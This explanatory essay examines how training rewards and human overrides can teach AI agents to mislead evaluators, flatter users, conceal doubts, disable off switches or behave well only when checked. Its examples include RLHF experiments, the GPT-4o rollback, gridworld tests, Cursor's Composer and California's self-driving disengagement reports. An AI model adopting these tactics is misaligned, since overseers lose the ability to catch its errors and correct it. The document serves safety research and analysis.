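Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment with real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers harder to spot.

For the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the passage. For the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Neither group knew whether an output came from the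 model before or after training.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots, and the other on people's judgments of arguments about this kind of question. The researchers did not have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

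| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves, but evaluators accepted more of their mistakes. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The students weren't being careless, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

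The trained question-answering model was better at defending wrong answers. It invented statistics that sounded authoritative, quoted selectively and argued more consistently. The original model also fabricated evidence, but often so clumsily that evaluators noticed. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all those tests, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

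When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward, not the training method alone, caused the problem. The programming result is less direct because the reward came from tests that stood in for people. But that reward was quite a good substitute, since it correlated with the evaluators' judgments at 0.59, nearly as closely as those judgments correlated with one another (0.63).

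Still, these were small models from 2023, and their evaluators worked under short time limits. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes or defend them better, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger. But it does show that models can mislead real people, not only simulated ones. The models learned from one group's preferences, or from an imitation of them, and then misled evaluators they had never encountered.

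The problem was also hard to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model that had learned through ordinary training to mislead people.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a public example of a milder problem, sycophancy. The company's rewards for training ChatGPT already covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and pleasing to users. The update added user ratings to these rewards and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ratings can do damage without being the largest part of a reward if they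 weaken the part that limits sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic version. General tests looked good, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

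OpenAI used ratings both to train the model and to help decide whether to release it. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will score well in both training and the release review. The testers' unease was useful because it didn't depend on the same ratings.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Flattery might raise ratings less if users gave them after learning how things turned out.

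Unlike the 2024 experiments, this episode involved a real product with real users. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The episode fits the theory that ratings encourage flattery, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o had learned to pick out vulnerable users or hide failures from them.

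### Do people really prefer flattery?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like agreement, so training on their preferences produces agreeable models. Some of the evidence supports this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested. In a human preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

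But agreement is often right, as when a user says that Paris is the capital of France. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers. The second dataset came from votes by Chatbot Arena's users. The third, Community Alignment, contains choices by people in five countries and was built to study differences in values.

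A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 examples, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The table shows how often the more agreeable answer was preferred minus how often the less agreeable one was, in percentage points.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
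|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morality or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is for agreement with users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say people teach models to flatter because they generally like flattery. Chatbot Arena is a troubling exception, because its users strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, and their preference for agreement was about twice as large when the stakes were high as when they were low. Of the three groups, they are also the most like ordinary users pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, since they vote on answers to their own questions. But the differences between the datasets may partly reflect what each group was asked to do, so we shouldn't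 treat them as fixed facts about people.

A weak preference can still have a large effect if training optimizes strongly enough for reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) represents the strength of this optimization with a number, β. A larger β moves the model further from its original behaviour and towards high-reward answers. In the standard formula, a reward advantage of d multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(βd).

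Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one 55% of the time. The reward model then gives flattery an advantage of log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2 points. If the original model flatters in 10% of its answers, training with β = 1 raises this to only 12%. With the same raters, β = 10 raises it to 45% and β = 20 to 86%. These figures assume that no other reward discourages flattery, so weakening OpenAI's main reward signal could have had a large effect.

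Replacing human raters with language models may not help. In a further experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the judge played these qualities down. The researchers had chosen these qualities because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and qualities chosen at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

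Information about the user had a larger effect, even without further training. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points. Many agents keep such profiles to serve their users better. In the therapy experiment, the chatbot used the same kind of information to identify users it could harm without getting a bad rating.

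## What does an agent learn when being overridden costs it reward?

Suppose the company in the invoice example gives its agent 1 point for every payment it makes and deducts 3 for every override. The open agent makes 95 payments and gets 8 overrides, so it scores 95 − 24 = 71. The concealing agent makes 100 payments and gets 2 overrides, so it scores 100 − 6 = 94. The company wanted fewer mistakes, but its reward now favours the concealing agent by 23 points, even though that agent's work is worth 31 less a day.

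Even without the deduction, the concealing agent scores 100 and the open agent scores 95, because a wrong payment that nobody catches earns a point like any other. With a penalty of k per override, the open agent scores 95 − 8k and the concealing agent scores 100 − 2k, so the gap is 5 + 6k and any penalty widens it. A bonus of one point per override would put the open agent ahead, 103 to 102, but the agent could then earn more by proposing payments that it expects the reviewer to stop.

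The penalty also rewards real improvement. An agent that learned to pay all 100 invoices correctly without help would score 100. But an open agent gains 23 points by concealing its doubts, after which becoming fully competent would add only 6 more. Concealment is probably also easier to learn than full competence.

The result would change if the company could see every wrong payment and deduct 5 points for each, matching the actual loss. The open agent would then score 71, against 64 − 6 = 58 for the concealing agent, and would stay ahead until the penalty passed about 5.2 points per override. Penalising overrides is dangerous when the score leaves out the errors they prevent.

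### How large a penalty makes it better not to ask?

In the off-switch game, a robot considers an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 2 on average, and deferring to a person who always decides correctly is worth 6. If the robot loses k points whenever the person switches it off, which happens with probability 0.4, deferring is worth 6 − 0.4k. At k = 3, deferring is worth 4.8, so the robot still does better by deferring. At k = 10 the two options are equal, and above that the robot does better by acting alone, even though the person would still be better off if it deferred.

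If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a smaller penalty is enough to make the robot act alone. Someone who errs 10% of the time switches the robot off with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, so deferring is worth 5 − 0.42k. Acting alone is better once k is above about 7.1.

More generally, let the action gain G with probability q and otherwise lose L. With a person who doesn't make mistakes, the two options are worth

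acting alone: qG − (1 − q)L

deferring: qG − (1 − q)k.

For any value of q, deferring is better than acting alone only if the penalty for an override, k, is smaller than the harm the override prevents, L. A flat penalty of 3 gives the robot a reason to ask about an action that might lose 10, but not about one that might lose 2. In the invoice example, the agent's score doesn't include the harm from a wrong payment, so any penalty is too large.

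A penalty can also make an agent too timid. Suppose the same action is worth +10 with probability 0.4 and −10 with probability 0.6. On average, acting alone is now worth −2, doing nothing is worth 0, and deferring is worth 4 − 0.6k. Once the penalty k is above about 6.7, the robot stops proposing the action, and the person loses a choice that was worth 4 on average.

### When the chosen action is not the executed action

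Overrides can reduce an agent's reward even if nobody deducts anything. When a person stops a delivery robot, it doesn't earn the reward for delivering the parcel. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) work out what agents learn from this under different training methods.

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that whatever action the agent chooses happens. The agent's *policy* gives the probability that it chooses each action in each situation, or *state*. Langlois and Everitt's *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a rule for the probability of each *executed* action, given the state and the policy. For example, a supervisor might let "continue" go ahead half the time and replace it with "stop" the other half.

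The rule can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as the action it has just chosen, so it can describe a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation and, if it misbehaves, blocks it in reality. The same model covers a robot whose commands no longer produce the intended movements because a motor is damaged.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which training can favour avoiding overrides. With an *adversarial state incentive*, training favours policies that steer towards states with less oversight, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch in advance. An invoice agent, for example, might schedule doubtful payments for hours when no reviewer is on duty. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, training favours actions that don't trigger an override, or policies that merely look acceptable to the supervisor. The same agent might describe a doubtful invoice as routine.

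These incentives come from the training objective, and an agent need not understand that it is avoiding a reviewer. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is usually the training process that adapts when the agent's surroundings change. Once training ends, the policy is fixed, so an agent that has learned to avoid a reviewer may keep doing so after the company drops the penalty.

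### Which training methods learn to avoid overrides?

Suppose an agent has to deliver a parcel. The direct route goes through a corridor, where a supervisor stops the agent half the time. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it delivers the parcel this way and 0 if it is stopped. A detour takes the agent past a button that disables the stop. Deliveries by the detour always succeed, but they take longer, so the reward is only 8.

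*Reward maximisation* means choosing the policy with the highest average total reward. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and moving towards those that earn the most. The direct route earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average and the detour earns 8, so the agent learns to disable the stop. Langlois and Everitt show that this objective can produce both adversarial incentives.

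*Q-learning* keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

reward + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) among the actions a′ available next),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards, which we can set to 1 here. When the supervisor stops the agent in the corridor, the agent's records show that it took the action "stop" and earned 0. The estimate for "continue" comes only from the runs in which the agent did continue, so it remains 10. Because Q-learning uses the higher of these two estimates, it values entering the corridor at 10 and prefers the direct route.

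The agent therefore keeps going into the corridor, and the supervisor keeps stopping it half the time. Langlois and Everitt prove a general result for the *Bellman optimality* objective, on which Q-learning is based. If the agent tries every action in every state often enough, it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever changed its actions, so neither adversarial incentive arises.

*Sarsa* works similarly but uses the estimate for one particular next action instead of the highest estimate. Overrides make it unclear which action to use. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that was executed, which in the corridor is "stop" half the time, so the estimate for entering is 5 and it learns the detour. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Once that policy favours "continue", the estimate for entering is 10 and it learns the direct route.

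| Training method | Value of entering the corridor | Value of the detour | Route learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 5 | 8 | Detour |
| Q-learning | 10 | 8 | Direct |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 8 | Direct |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | 8 | Detour |

Empirical Sarsa has the state incentive but not the policy incentive. It accounts for overrides at later steps but values the current action as if nobody would override it.

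Q-learning's indifference depends on how actions are recorded. If the action is logged as "continue" even when the supervisor stopped the agent, the estimate for "continue" falls to 5 and Q-learning takes the detour as well. The placement of a penalty also matters. If the company deducts k points from the action "stop", the higher estimate in the corridor is still 10 and nothing changes. If it deducts them from the step before, as RLIF does, entering the corridor is worth 10 − k/2, and the agent learns the detour once k is above 4.

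Langlois and Everitt infer an agent's incentives from diagrams of what influences what, but Kenton and colleagues warn that such diagrams can mislead if one part of the system adapts to another. Their example is a recommendation system that gets its reward from a model's predictions of users' clicks instead of from real clicks. The diagram shows no incentive for the system to change users' opinions. But if its developers fitted the model to past clicks, the way people react to recommendations still affects the reward. The same problem could arise if a company trained a reward model on its reviewers' past overrides. The results about which policy Q-learning finds don't depend on the diagrams, because they are proved separately.

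### Safe interruptibility

The result for Q-learning goes back to *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). They wanted agents that learn neither to avoid nor to seek interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting earns, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

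Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so that it doesn't look like part of the task. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as "stop moving". The probability of each action is then

θI × (its probability under the substitute policy) + (1 − θI) × (its probability under the agent's own policy),

where I is the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the agent then complies. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task.

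Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property under standard assumptions and that ordinary Sarsa doesn't. They also show how to repair Sarsa by updating on the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen, a method Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa. They extend the idea to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but the result shows that even a very capable learner need not resist interruption.

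The proofs require θ to stay below 1 during learning, because an agent that is always interrupted in some situation never learns what would have happened there otherwise. One schedule sets θ = 1 − c/log(t) after t steps, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this, but few operators would want an emergency stop that sometimes fails.

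Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward for the task is already correct. This is reasonable when the robot is interrupted because of rain, which has nothing to do with how well it works. But a reviewer usually stops a payment because something is wrong with it. An agent that learns nothing from the override will propose the same payment again, unless the mistake reduces its reward in some other way.

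When a company runs many agents from one server, interrupting individual agents may also change the joint policy that the server learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns of this risk.

### Tests in small simulated worlds

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in a very small world where an agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality. Both versions have a flaw that the agent can exploit. In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent gets a reward of −3.

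Each method's 100 training runs all produced the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules and allow for the one run in ten in which the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose.

| Training method | Setting chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, run aborted | −2.6 |
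| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, run aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| (Honest policy, for comparison) | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy learned to behave well only when the supervisor was checking. It needed far more training than the other methods to find this policy, but nobody programmed it to deceive. A company that ranked these agents by reward would choose this deceptive one and put Q-learning last. But Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are the safest of these methods, because an agent that keeps getting caught alerts the supervisor to the flaw in its reward.

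They also used two tests from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). One resembles the parcel example. An agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. On the way, it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which leaves it stuck until the run ends after 100 steps. If it reached the goal in 10 steps, it would end up with 40, but if it got stuck, it would lose about 100. A button on a longer route disables the interruption. The evolution strategy and empirical Sarsa learned to press the button. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa didn't, though individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between pressing it and not pressing it.

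In the other test, the agent can drink whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky and did badly, while the other two methods avoided it. A method that ignores a supervisor's changes to its actions will also ignore damage that changes them. To get the right behaviour in both cases, the designer must decide in advance which changes the agent should learn about, and record them accordingly.

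Human judgments can also teach an agent to leave an off switch alone. *Parenting* (2019) describes a method in which a person, the "parent", compares short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The agent gets no reward for speed. After 50 queries in a similar world, the agent's preferred policy never pressed the button in 100 trials. A parent who sees the agent heading for the button will prefer another clip. The method wouldn't help if the agent could disable its oversight where the parent couldn't see it.

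### Do these results apply to language models?

Companies usually train language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which make well-rewarded choices more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover these methods, and Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues list them as not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple change sometimes helps.

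Langlois and Everitt ran one experiment with a basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE. The agent had three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1, and the override rule made an action less likely to happen the more strongly the agent favoured it. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action, which often led to the best one, and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning favoured the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the best action and the middle one and earned −0.54. REINFORCE therefore behaved neither like a reward maximiser nor like Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

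In the parcel example, what the agent learns depends largely on what the developers do with the runs that the supervisor stopped. If they train on every run with its full reward, the corridor earns an average of 5 and the detour earns 8, so training will tend to favour the detour.

They might instead leave only the overridden step out of the calculation. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual practice in policy-gradient methods. Training no longer counts the supervisor's "stop" as the agent's own choice. But the earlier decision to enter the corridor still leads to an average reward of 5, so the agent should again learn to take the detour.

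Discarding the stopped runs would fix the parcel example, because the direct route would then look worth 10. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs is likely to introduce another bias. Suppose an action gains 10 half the time and would lose 10 the other half, and the supervisor stops all the losing runs and no others. Every remaining run earned 10, although the action averages zero without supervision. The agent would learn to take the action whenever it could and rely on the supervisor to catch the failures.

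An agent can also learn from the supervisor's action. Ma and colleagues had language models supervise a learner in simulated control tasks and adjust its actions when it was doing badly. The learner, which estimates the value of actions much as Q-learning does, stored the adjusted action and its result. It could then find out whether the adjusted action was better, without losing reward for being overridden. In theory, the supervisor doesn't have to be an expert, but it has to do better than the learner whenever it steps in. In four simple games, this method earned more reward than three standard methods of exploration.

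Developers could also try to prevent overrides from reducing the agent's reward. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving the agent into a simulation when someone presses the override button, so that it can finish the task there and collect its reward. Other proposals would give the agent extra reward to make up for what it lost.

We have no theorem for predicting what a language model will learn from overrides. But training on total reward gives no general protection against learning to avoid them, and the most direct way of counting an override gives the model more reward for avoiding it.

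### What Composer learned from its users

The training reward for Cursor's coding model, Composer, includes users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues (2026) explain that Cursor trains on real sessions because simulated programming tasks reproduce the computer quite well but the user poorly.

Cursor tries to train each version of its model on sessions with that version. The rewards are noisy, so it needs a lot of data to see any improvement. Jackson and colleagues say that using sessions with older versions would add to the difficulty and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

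The improvements of 2% to 3% in user reactions came from a live comparison that used version 1.5 of the model. Response delay also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the fall in complaints. Jackson and colleagues don't report the trial's size or the uncertainty in these figures, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

The deliberately broken tool calls show how discarding data can distort training. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earned nothing because Cursor threw the example away. Composer could learn to make broken calls even though they never appeared in its training data, because when training makes failed attempts less likely, something else has to become more likely, and broken calls were the only response that was never penalised.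 Once a broken call counts as a failure and earns −1, an honest attempt is better even if its chance of success is small.

Composer's use of clarifying questions to put off risky edits was a harder case. A good assistant also asks when a request is unclear, but it stops asking once it knows enough. Jackson and colleagues say a quirk in their reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed.

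Cursor hasn't published the formula, but a simple reward shows how this could happen. Suppose an edit earns 0 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user removes it, while a question earns 0. On average, asking then earns at least as much as editing, however confident the model is. Now suppose a kept edit earns 1 and a question earns −0.2. If the user keeps the edit with probability p, editing earns 2p − 1 on average, which beats asking when p is above 0.4. The model would then have a reason to ask about doubtful edits and make the rest.

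In Langlois and Everitt's terms, both habits look like responses to an adversarial policy incentive, because Composer chose actions that could not trigger a bad reaction. They are also good evidence that the problem occurs outside small simulated worlds, since a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. But Jackson and colleagues chose which examples to publish, and they don't say how common the broken calls became or how long either habit lasted.

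Cursor's researchers argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will react badly, so each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible when a model keeps asking questions, since users can see that they have no code. It is much less plausible for errors users can't see, and Cursor discovered even the questioning by monitoring edit rates.

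User reactions are also only part of how Cursor trains its models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says that the reinforcement learning for Composer 2.5 took place in a simulated version of the product.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks. Composer's users currently respond to an edit within about an hour, but in future they may check in only every few hours and judge a finished piece of work. An agent should find it harder to avoid a judgment of the whole result by asking a well-timed question. But the user will have watched less of the work, and the agent will have had more chances to hide what went wrong.

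## What happened when human takeovers became a public score for self-driving cars?

In 2014, California began requiring companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report how often a person had to take over. Journalists and investors used the reports to rank the companies. A learning agent may avoid overrides that reduce its reward, but in California the companies and their drivers also had a reason to make takeovers look rare.

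### What companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a rule in the California Code of Regulations, defined a *disengagement* as a deactivation of the self-driving mode because the technology had failed or because safe driving required the test driver to take control immediately. The driver could start a disengagement by overriding the software, or the software could start one by handing back control.

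By 1 January each year, a company had to report its disengagements for the twelve months to the end of November. For each one, it had to describe the cause in plain language and state the type of road, whether the car had a driver, and whether the driver, the software, a passenger or a remote operator started it. It also had to report how far each car drove in self-driving mode each month.

The reports left out a lot of driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) didn't require companies to include tests in simulation, on private roads or in other states, or driving by cars in commercial service, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

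### How the reports became a ranking

Dividing a company's miles by its disengagements gives *miles per disengagement*, which looks like a measure of how well its cars drive. Waymo, Google's sister company, used its results as publicity. In *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017), it cited a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 safety-related disengagements per thousand miles as a marked improvement in its technology. Waymo (2019) also announced that the rate had halved in 2018, but added that progress on safety required more data than disengagements alone.

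Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was competing for first place. *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don't Add Up* (Niedermeyer, 2018) reports that its co-founder Kyle Vogt predicted it would soon get there. The table shows how close Cruise came. The later figures are from *Waymo joins backlash against California self-driving data requirement* (Lincoln Daily News) and *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021).

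| Reporting year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,595 | about 1,300 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |

The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. One reason for caution is that chance could change the ranking. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* lists 68 disengagements for Cruise in about 831,000 miles in 2019. With six fewer, Cruise would have had about 13,400 miles per disengagement and overtaken Waymo. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate, a count of 68 will typically vary by about 8, its square root, so chance alone could account for a difference of six.

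### Easy routes and missing takeovers

A company could raise its miles per disengagement by driving on easy roads. *Why miles per disengagement misses the point*, a HackerNoon article by the self-driving truck company Starsky Robotics, compares the 1,100 miles of motorway from Houston to Phoenix with the same distance in New York or San Francisco. The motorway would surely be easier for the software. A truck might have several disengagements one week on a difficult new road and none the next week on a familiar one, without having improved.

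Vogt accused the industry of exploiting this. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he describes unnamed companies choosing their demonstration routes carefully, avoiding areas with cyclists and pedestrians, and limiting which manoeuvres the car will attempt.

The exemptions could also make a company look worse than it was. *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road*, an article from the law firm Fenwick, gives the example of a company that tests its newest and buggiest software near its California headquarters while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona. Only the California tests would appear in the reports.

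Companies also had some freedom to decide which takeovers to count, because whether safe driving required one depends on what the car would otherwise have done. Suppose a driver grabs the wheel near a pedestrian, and a simulation later shows that the car would have passed with a few centimetres to spare. One company might leave this takeover out because the car would have hit nobody, while another might report it because no safe driver passes that close.

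Niedermeyer describes four takeovers that outsiders witnessed but Cruise left out of its 2017 report. In two of them, the car sat still behind a taco truck or a bus that partly blocked the lane until its driver steered around it. Niedermeyer infers that Cruise didn't count these as failures because the cars were still planning a response. Nobody was in imminent danger, and Cruise reported more than 100 other disengagements that year. But outsiders saw only a little of Cruise's driving, so we can't tell how many similar takeovers were missing.

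Some descriptions that companies did file were too vague to be useful. According to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, the DMV made eight companies, including Waymo and Cruise, clarify their reports for 2017.

Even a large improvement could be hard to interpret. Cruise went from 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second. The company credited both technical upgrades and new testing procedures, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

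### The driver who stopped intervening

Choosing easy routes distorts the score without making the tests more dangerous, but Starsky found that its own drivers could distort it in a riskier way.

Early on, the company displayed miles per disengagement prominently on a status board, and managers made it clear that investors cared about the number. The number improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer went out with the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had been taking over only when the truck threatened other traffic, believing that this helped the company.

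The figure was for internal use and investors, so this isn't evidence that anyone falsified a report to the state. Starsky also gives no dates or numbers. But the story is embarrassing enough to be believable, and it's easy to see how the score could change so much.

The same truck can score worse with a more careful driver. Suppose it drives 10,000 miles and makes 20 mistakes that call for a takeover, 10 of them on an empty road. If the driver takes over every time, the truck gets 500 miles per disengagement. If the driver takes over only when there is traffic, it gets 1,000. If the driver corrects all 20 mistakes and takes over another 20 times out of caution, it gets 250.

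People can therefore suppress the signal from overrides without lying or meaning any harm, even if the machine has learned nothing about avoiding them. Engineers also lose information, because they rely on takeovers to find out what to fix.

The same thing could happen with the invoice agent. If its reviewers know that each override counts against an agent their team depends on, they may let a doubtful payment through, especially a small one. Making the agent more honest wouldn't solve this, because even if it flagged every doubtful invoice, the reviewers could still approve them. The robot experiments in which interventions worked well as a training signal didn't have this problem because the supervisors had no reason to protect the robot's score.

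Starsky says the episode made it rethink its metrics and how it explained them to investors. It still considered miles per disengagement useful for comparing versions of its software on similar runs, but preferred more direct measures, such as how well the truck stayed in the centre of its lane.

### Arguments for dropping or keeping the reports

By early 2020, the two leading companies, Waymo and Cruise, were both publicly criticising the metric. Claims Journal (2020) quotes Vogt calling it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. He pointed out that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or in situations the car could have handled. Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do.

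Both companies had a stake in the metric, since they had to file the reports and the public judged them by the results. Waymo had promoted its figures when it was far ahead, and it criticized the metric when its lead over Cruise had shrunk to 8%. But Vogt can't simply have been making excuses for a bad score, because Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134%.

Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, also had professional ties to the industry. In *What do California disengagement reports tell us*, he explains that companies train safety drivers to take over if they feel at all uncomfortable, and that many takeovers therefore prevent nothing. In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, Templeton (2019) argues that the state was measuring the quality of prototypes when it should have measured the safety of the tests. He also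 warned that companies might do unsafe things to improve their figures, as Starsky's driver did for an internal version of the same metric.

Templeton suggested that in the early years, companies should have to pay two or three times the usual cost of a crash. That would give them a reason to prevent harm without discouraging takeovers. But crashes are much rarer than takeovers, so a regulator that waited for crashes would learn about problems more slowly.

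Others valued the reports because they had few alternatives. Consumer Watchdog argued that the public could find out what happened in tests on public roads only because of California's rules, as states such as Arizona and Michigan had no similar requirement. Even Vogt thought the data was "really great" for giving the public a sense of what was happening, according to GM Authority's *GM Cruise Co-Founder and CTO Kyle Vogt Says It's Time for New AV Safety Metric* (2020). In the 2023–24 session, legislators considered *CA AB3061*, a bill that would have extended disengagement reports to cars in commercial service, but those cars were still exempt in February 2026.

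These are good arguments for publishing the data, and they don't depend on using it as a score. But it was hard to publish the data without people using it as one. The DMV didn't rank companies, but anyone could divide a company's miles by its disengagements. An operator that records overrides and promises not to count them may have the same problem if clients or investors can see the record.

### What replaced disengagement reports

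By 2025, the reports covered only a small part of the driving. Test cars logged about 9 million miles in the last reporting year, nearly half without a driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half with passengers.

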